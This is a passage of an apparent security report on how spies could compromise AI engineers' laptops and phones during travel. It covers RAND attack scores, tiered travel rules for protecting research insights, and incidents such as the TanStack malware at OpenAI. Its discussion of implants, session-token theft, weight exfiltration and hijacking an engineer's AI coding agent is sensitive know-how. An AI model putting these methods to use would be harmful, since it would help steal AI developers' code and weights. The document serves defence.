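| Level | Staff and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Score | Chance of success |
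|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Up to 20% |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, company insiders | 3 | 40–60% |
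| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 | 60–80% |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 5 | Over 80% |

Insiders are in OC3 because they already have access, although they have much less money and expertise than a criminal group. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

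### What a score of 4 means

A score of 4 means an estimated 60–80% chance that one OC4 operation against one company would succeed, not that spies will compromise the devices of 60–80% of traveling engineers. The estimate accounts for whether the company has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. The attack must also bring the attacker closer to the model weights, so breaking into a laptop that doesn't help reach them does not count as a success.

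RAND told the experts to assume an average technology company with basic defenses. Its summary of defenses first lists disk encryption one level higher, so the scores may be too high for a company whose laptops all have encryption and a startup PIN.

The scores for the least capable attackers may now be too low, because the experts rated these attackers before YellowKey made it quick and cheap to unlock many Windows laptops. But an amateur would still have to find the right engineer, get into the room and know how to use what was on the laptop.

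An attacker with a low score may still be able to get into a hotel room, because the score is about reaching model weights. RAND scores bypassing physical access controls at 1 for OC1 through OC3, and mentions break-ins with the Onity device as an example of that attack. The burglar Aaron Cashatt opened dozens of rooms that way, but he was looking for things to sell.

RAND's account of the hotel-room attack includes a method that doesn't require tampering with the laptop. An intruder hides a camera in the room, films the owner typing the password, and uses that password to unlock a copy of the encrypted drive. This would work if the password alone unlocks the drive, but not with a BitLocker PIN, which can't unlock the copy without the original laptop.

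The public evidence behind the high scores for states is thin. RAND gives two examples, neither involving an employee of an AI developer: the US border search of NASA engineer Sidd Bikkannavar's phone and the suspected copying of Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez's laptop in China. Bikkannavar knew about the search, and the copying remains unconfirmed.

The experts may have had better evidence that they could not share. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a good reason to take their scores seriously, but it also means outsiders cannot check them.

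### The 2026 study

Twenty experts took part in the second study: ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten responded separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants included four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people) and three in hardware security. Only one was an expert in AI research.

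Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked the experts to judge, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible, then combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. This score measures the experts' agreement as much as the attack's likelihood. If every expert thought an attack had a 60% chance and called it feasible, the attack would presumably get a 5.

The study does not give its scores for individual attacks, including the one on hotel rooms and airports. It cites Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix covers dividing secrets among separate groups of staff. The 2024 scores of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 are therefore the only published ones, and outsiders cannot tell whether the experts thought the danger had grown.

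The experts considered some attacks feasible even for an amateur. The text's examples include using exposed passwords, tricking employees and exploiting badly configured systems, but not gaining access to a traveler's device.

### Why travel matters more for insights

A company can keep model weights off its engineers' laptops by storing them only on servers, which RAND's 2024 benchmark requires from security level 2 upward. A spy who copies an engineer's laptop at such a company may find a way to log in to the servers, but won't find the weights. The weights of the biggest models also take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours.

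Insights are harder to keep in one place because engineers need them for their work, so they are spread across code, notes, messages and people's memories. Some are only a few lines long. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider attacks on devices away from the office more important for stealing research insights than for stealing model weights. Researchers often travel to conferences, collaborators and customers, and their laptops carry research code and documents. Home offices may also lack the physical security of a company building.

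The study adds six attacks to the 2024 list, and five of them involve watching, listening or talking to people. One is shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person. In a 2016 experiment that the study cites, testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and captured sensitive information this way in 91% of attempts. About half of these took less than 15 minutes. The experiment took place in workplaces, so it does not measure the risk on a plane or in a hotel lobby, where strangers can sit close by but may not know whose screen to read.

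Theft of insights is also less worrying in some ways. A thief needs only computers to run stolen weights, but needs computing power, data and engineers to apply an insight. Some insights lose their value within weeks. The researchers note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. In that case, it would not need the strictest travel rules for insights.

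### Travel rules by security level

The study proposes five security levels for insights, each meant to stop attackers at the matching step of the OC scale. A company at one level also follows the rules of every level below it. The stricter device rules start at level 3 because RAND's 2024 method assigns defenses against an attack to the lowest level at which the attackers scored above 1. For devices away from the office, that level is OC3.

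| Level | Main rules for devices and travel |
|---|---|
| 2 | Encrypt every device that stores insights; be able to wipe phones and laptops remotely |
| 3 | No personal devices for AI research; no USB drives without a controlled exception; periodic deep inspections |
| 4 | Restrictions on international travel, with advance approval; remote work only from approved fixed locations |
| 5 | No remote work on insights; security review and senior approval for high-risk trips, or a ban |

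At level 3, the ban on personal devices applies even to connections through a VPN or remote desktop. During a deep inspection, specialists check the firmware and settings, and may take the device apart to look for hidden radios, storage or keystroke recorders that checks of the drive and firmware can miss. The inspections are periodic, and the study does not link them to trips. An employer could make them more useful by inspecting devices just before departure and again on return.

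The Level 3 recommendations also include turning off hibernation, so that the laptop does not save its memory contents to the drive. This conflicts with Microsoft's advice to use hibernation instead of sleep, but an engineer can follow both recommendations by shutting the laptop down completely before leaving it.

More seriously, the study's detailed list requires disk encryption but does not mention pre-boot authentication. A company could meet that requirement with BitLocker's default setting, which many of the laboratory attacks defeat. A startup PIN would cost far less than most of the measures at level 4.

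Level 4 would change an engineer's trip much more. Only a small number of approved offices would have access to systems that hold insights, so working from a hotel or shared workspace would be forbidden, even over a VPN. Nadine could still attend her five-day conference if her employer approved the trip, but she could not open the company's code there. Her employer would also combine records of staff travel to high-risk places with building-entry logs and records of unusual meetings and communications to look for employees who might be leaking secrets.

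At level 5, staff may discuss insights only in approved secure areas. Travel restrictions cover countries and events where the employer thinks someone might target or recruit its staff. The company might bar some employees from certain places entirely and require them to live on site or nearby. The aim is to protect what people know as well as what they carry. China's reported travel curbs on AI staff have a similar aim.

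The detailed list has no rule about clean devices. They would make a large difference at level 3, where an engineer can still take research code abroad on a company laptop. At level 4 they would add less protection for insights, because the traveler cannot log in to the systems that hold those insights.

### Disagreement over cost

The experts largely agreed on the basic defenses at levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and rooms shielded against radio signals. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with a background in intelligence considered them essential for defending against states.

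This may be partly because each group knows different cases. Corporate security teams mostly deal with phishing and stolen passwords, while intelligence officers may have seen operations that never became public. They have also spent their careers on the most determined attackers, whom many companies will never face.

Measures that slow down research or make collaboration harder were also highly controversial, though the two sides mostly accepted each other's facts. Supporters did not deny the disruption, and those worried about it generally did not deny that the measures would help. They disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption, a question that an expert on hotel locks or encryption is no better placed to answer than the company itself.

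### People as the greater threat

Workshop participants repeatedly named human intelligence as the most serious threat to insights. An employee may give something away in a conference talk or a friendly conversation without noticing. In elicitation, a spy steers such a conversation toward the information they want. A clean laptop does not protect against this, and conferences are a good place to try it because they are full of researchers who enjoy discussing their work. The Chinese intelligence officer Yanjun Xu combined invited talks with attacks on his guests' computers.

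The gap between attacks on people and attacks on devices is smaller in the 2024 scores. RAND scored bribery at 4 for OC3, one point above access to devices away from the office, and scored the two equally at every other level. Attackers have little reason to pay for a team in a hotel if they can get a password by email. RAND scored tricking employees, for example with a phishing email, at 3 for amateurs, 4 for OC2 and 5 for every higher level.

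The stronger emphasis on people in 2026 makes sense because a person can pass on an insight in conversation but cannot recite a model's weights. The choice of participants may also have contributed, because three of the 20 specialized in human intelligence attacks.

### What the scores leave out

Expert ratings are useful for comparing attacks, especially when the best evidence is secret. They are reasonable grounds for a company worried about foreign intelligence services to protect traveling laptops, and for one worried only about amateurs to spend its money elsewhere first.

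The ratings do not give the risk per trip, because they leave out how often anyone tries. Suppose an OC4 group went after an engineer's devices on one trip in 1,000. With a 60–80% chance of success, it would succeed on about seven trips in 10,000. If it tried on one trip in ten, it would succeed on about 700 in 10,000, but the score would still be 4.

The two studies are also not independent. Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both, and the 2026 study takes its account of hotel rooms and airports from the 2024 one. The 2026 study adds a good argument that engineers' laptops are worth attacking, but no new case of anyone attacking one in a hotel room or at an airport.

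## What a compromised engineer's device could yield at an AI developer

No public case, in RAND's studies or elsewhere, shows anyone compromising the laptop or phone of an AI developer's employee during a trip. Intruders have reached devices at technology companies, including two AI developers, by other routes. These incidents are a reasonable guide to what a traveler's device could yield, because an implant gives access to the same files and logins whether it arrived in a hotel room or in a software download.

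### Two infected devices at OpenAI

TanStack is a collection of free code packages that programmers build into websites and apps. In May 2026 hackers published infected versions of some of them. The Hacker News (2026) quotes TanStack's explanation that the attackers made the project's automated build system steal its token for publishing new versions. Programmers' computers download such packages during ordinary work, so the attackers did not need anyone at OpenAI to open a suspicious email.

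According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected two employees' devices. The attackers then entered some of the internal code repositories those employees could access and looked for credentials. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers took a limited number of credentials and nothing else from the repositories. It found no evidence that they had used the credentials, altered its software, or accessed customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

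OpenAI still had to isolate the affected systems, end user sessions, replace every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restrict the release of new code. The repositories also contained signing certificates, which let a computer verify that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief with a certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates for its Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps, and told Mac users to update before it revoked the old certificate on June 12.

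After a similar attack in March through another package, Axios, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but the two infected devices had not received them yet.

OpenAI is describing its own security failure, so it has a motive to understate the damage. But it hired an outside forensics firm and disclosed the missing settings, which it could have left out. The malware was built to collect credentials from as many victims as possible. A spy who targeted OpenAI and controlled the same two devices for a week might also have read the code.

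The Hacker News reports that a related program, spread through other packages, took every environment variable (a setting in which programmers often store passwords) from Linux computers, along with keys for logging in to other servers and credentials for cloud services. The French AI developer Mistral said that the attack had reached one developer's device but that it had found no evidence of a breach of its infrastructure. The hackers nevertheless offered about 5 gigabytes of what they described as Mistral's internal source code for $25,000. It is unclear whether any of it came from that device.

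### A home computer and a staff forum

According to a 2023 account by LastPass, which makes a password manager, an intruder used a software engineer's work laptop in 2022 to steal source code and technical documents. The intruder then targeted one of only four engineers who had access to the keys for the company's cloud backups. A known flaw in a media program on this engineer's home computer let the intruder install a keystroke recorder, which captured the engineer's master password after the engineer had passed the second login check.

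The master password opened the engineer's work vault, and the keys inside opened backups that included customers' password vaults. The intruder was active in the cloud storage between August 12 and October 26. LastPass found this activity hard to distinguish from the engineer's own work because the intruder used genuine credentials.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. How the hacker got in is not public, so the breach may not have involved an employee's device. But it shows that staff discussions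 can reveal a model's design to someone without access to the model itself.

### What the device holds and what it opens

An engineer's laptop usually contains notes on recent experiments and a working copy of some code. How much of the company's research this exposes depends on how the company divides its work. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own, according to people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

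The best way to limit this loss is to give engineers only the code they need, but that can make their work harder. When OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. One person complained, "You either had everything or nothing," according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the policy.

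Chat access is hard to restrict by project because people from many projects use the same channels. A laptop may store only recent messages, but a logged-in session can give access to years of them. Deleting old messages and restricting sensitive channels would limit what an intruder could read.

Session tokens can give a thief access to far more than the laptop contains. Short sessions limit how long a copied token stays useful, and hardware-bound keys can make it useless on another computer. Employers can also use device checks, which admit only company-managed laptops with current updates. These defenses work best against a thief using a different machine, because an implant on the engineer's own laptop passes the device check and can use any session the engineer opens. Alerts for unusual login locations, another common defense, are also less useful during travel, because a login from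 a foreign hotel looks normal when the employer knows the engineer is there.

**Cloud keys** let programs use the company's servers and storage. They often work without a second login factor, because a program cannot touch a physical security key. A company can limit the damage from theft by issuing keys that expire within hours and give access only to what one task requires. It can also require a second person's approval for access to its most valuable servers, so that one engineer's keys are not enough.

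**AI coding agents** are a newer risk. They read code, run commands and edit files for the engineer, sometimes with all the engineer's permissions. An intruder who controls the laptop could read the records of past sessions, which may include code and pasted passwords, or give the agent new instructions. If the agent runs on the company's servers, it could keep working after the engineer closes the laptop. The intruder could also use the agent to find a few important files among thousands, which might take an outsider weeks without it.

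US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing reported by AsiaOne, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was most likely to meet Saudi ministers. An intruder with access to an engineer's session could presumably ask the same questions and use the answers to plan an attack on the executives' devices during the trip.

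An employer can give each AI agent its own account, limited to one project, and log the agent's actions. Risky actions should require approval on a separate device or from a colleague, because an implant on the engineer's laptop could click "approve" there. A second engineer should also review any code changes an agent makes before they take effect.

The owner's contacts can help a spy decide whom to approach next, especially if messages reveal that a colleague is in debt or unhappy at work. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that some people now record all their conversations so that AI systems can search them. These recordings may include things the owner would otherwise have told only a spouse or therapist, which a thief could use for blackmail. Changing passwords does not stop a thief from using information already taken. The only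 effective way to limit the harm is to carry few contacts and messages, for example by traveling with a clean phone.

Someone who copied an engineer's laptop at the border would have the engineer's code, notes and any session tokens that still worked. If they also installed an implant, they could use the engineer's accounts whenever the engineer logged in.

Nadine can also reach the servers that store the model weights. If her employer requires a second person's approval, the intruder would have to get a colleague to approve a request Nadine never made. A busy colleague might do so without calling her to check.

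### A terabyte and a research note

A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up one terabyte. Sending it at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. At the same speed, a 50-kilobyte research note, roughly 8,000 words of plain text, would take 0.004 seconds, and the 5 gigabytes of Mistral code that hackers offered would take less than seven minutes.

Anthropic uses this difference to protect its model weights. In a May 2025 report, it described limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that it has time to notice and block a theft. At 1 megabit per second, for example, a terabyte would take about 93 days to transfer. The research note would take less than half a second, so the limit does almost nothing to protect it.

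Copying the weights could take much less than 22 hours, because they do not have to pass through the laptop. An intruder might use the engineer's login to send them from the company's servers directly to another data center, which would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The intruder could also compress the weights to half their size, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. The size of the weights slows a theft only if the developer controls what leaves its servers. Anthropic called its own limits on outbound data preliminary.

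An intruder who compromises an engineer's laptop is much more likely to get credentials, code and research notes than model weights. The notes and some of the code are already on the laptop, and the credentials are stored on it or pass through it when the engineer logs in. To get the weights, the intruder has to find the right server, get permission to use it and send out a large amount of data, and the company could notice at any of these steps. Once someone has read the stolen notes, the company can't make them secret again, though it may be able to cancel stolen credentials before anyone uses them.

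### What China might want

Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified in April 2026 that China had limited reason to steal American AI until recently, when the leading models became useful for hacking. At the time, Anthropic was not offering its Mythos model to the public, so Lohn argued that China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Anthropic has since released a model of the same class for general use, which weakens the argument for stealing Mythos but not for stealing newer models that developers keep to themselves.

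AI companies also have information about thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which Lohn thinks makes them more attractive targets. A description of one flaw can fit in a short text file, which could easily be on an engineer's laptop. If nobody has fixed the flaw, that file could be worth more to an intelligence service than most research notes.

Some of Lohn's evidence suggests that China is less eager for American models. It blocks American AI services, and as of April it had bought none of the American chips the US had recently allowed it to buy. Lohn thinks Chinese developers are trying to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough, while American developers want the most capable models at any cost. If so, a note on how to train a model cheaply might interest China more than the weights of a model that is expensive to run. The leading US developers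 also accuse China of training models on the outputs of American ones, which doesn't require access to an engineer's laptop.

Lohn also expects stolen files to become more useful. A thief with the plans for a complex machine may not be able to run it without engineers who have decades of experience. Companies are now writing down more of that experience so that AI agents can use it, which also makes it easier to copy.

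### Developers' own security measures

Anthropic's 2025 report lists employee devices first among six main routes for an attack, with infected files, phishing and device theft as examples. The company lets only approved programs run on its devices, which should stop simple spyware. Access to model weights requires a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and it expires automatically. The report also mentions short sessions, company-managed laptop settings and device checks.

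These measures would make Nadine's laptop much less useful to a thief, but they have two limits. The standard behind them, ASL-3, is about protecting model weights, though Anthropic's wider security program also covers other intellectual property. The standard also does not aim to stop state programs that specifically target the company. Spies who entered an Anthropic engineer's hotel room to copy research notes would fall outside it for both reasons. The 2025 report may not describe Anthropic's current defenses, because the company has since revised the underlying policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

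Some OpenAI employees had been warning about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", AsiaOne reports. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. One of AsiaOne's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

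Other measures protect offices or monitor staff for disloyalty. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices and hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for roles that monitor its own staff, and most Meta employees cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These precautions do not protect a laptop that an engineer takes to a hotel.

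### An executive's phone and an engineer's laptop

The recorder at OpenAI gives some idea of what an executive's phone could reveal. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the conference room often covered research, product plans, and dealings with governments and business partners. OpenAI found the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, about two days after it was installed. An implant on an executive's phone could record similar conversations wherever the executive went, and a sweep of the room would not find it.

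OpenAI initially said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). In November, prosecutors alleged that he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a file can be confidential without being source code. No court has tested the allegations.

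The table compares what an intruder might get from each device. It presents judgments based on what people in these jobs usually need.

| | Executive's phone | Engineer's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable contents | Email, business plans, negotiating positions | Code and research notes |
| What the logins open | Mailbox, calendar, internal documents | Code repositories, servers, AI agents |
| What the microphone records | Strategy and dealings with governments | Technical discussions |
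| Value of the contacts | Officials, investors and business partners to impersonate | Colleagues to recruit |
| How a spy could learn of the trip | News reports or the host | Conference program or an invitation |

An engineer's laptop is a better target than an executive's phone for someone who wants to copy the company's technology or get closer to obtaining its model weights. The phone would reveal more about the company's plans. Some executives, especially technical founders, may also have access to code, so one device could give an intruder both the code and the plans. These executives should give up any access they don't need before they travel.

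If an engineer's device is compromised, the employer can quickly end the engineer's sessions and replace the cloud keys. Those steps help much less when an executive's phone has recorded a negotiation, because the other side may already know the company's position.

### Whether a spy would need to travel

A spy service can often attack an AI developer without going near its staff. The TanStack malware reached two OpenAI devices through a routine download. In September 2026, researchers using Claude tools got into OpenAI employees' accounts and the company's internal code, and submitted a harmless code change to prove they had access. They received a $6,500 bounty, according to *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* (Uko, 2026). The bounty doesn't measure what the attack cost, but it suggests that reaching OpenAI's code did not take an intelligence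 service's budget.

Lohn says most major intrusions have resulted from basic failures, such as default passwords or a missing second login factor. RAND's experts rated phishing above access to travelers' devices for all but the most capable attackers. Remote attackers also take less personal risk. A failed phishing email has almost no consequences for the sender, whereas the Chinese officer Yanjun Xu went to prison after traveling to meet an engineer.

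This is a good objection for most attackers, and it may be one reason no case involving a traveling AI employee has become public. It is weaker when remote methods have failed, which is when Russia's GRU sent hackers abroad, according to US prosecutors. An attacker may also know that an employer lets only its own laptops connect and requires a physical security key. A stolen password is then of little use, but an implant on the engineer's laptop could still work.

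A government can also easily get physical access to a device when the engineer is in its country, and its officers run little risk of arrest. It may prefer physical access even when a remote attack would work, because the employer's security team is less likely to notice. A government that wants to hear a private meeting may need access to a phone that will be in the room.

Better remote security could therefore make travelers' laptops more attractive targets, because passwords and copied tokens would no longer work on other computers. Hardware-bound keys and device checks are still worth having because they stop many easier attacks. But employers that adopt them should also protect traveling laptops, first by requiring a startup PIN and having engineers leave behind any code and access they don't need for the trip.
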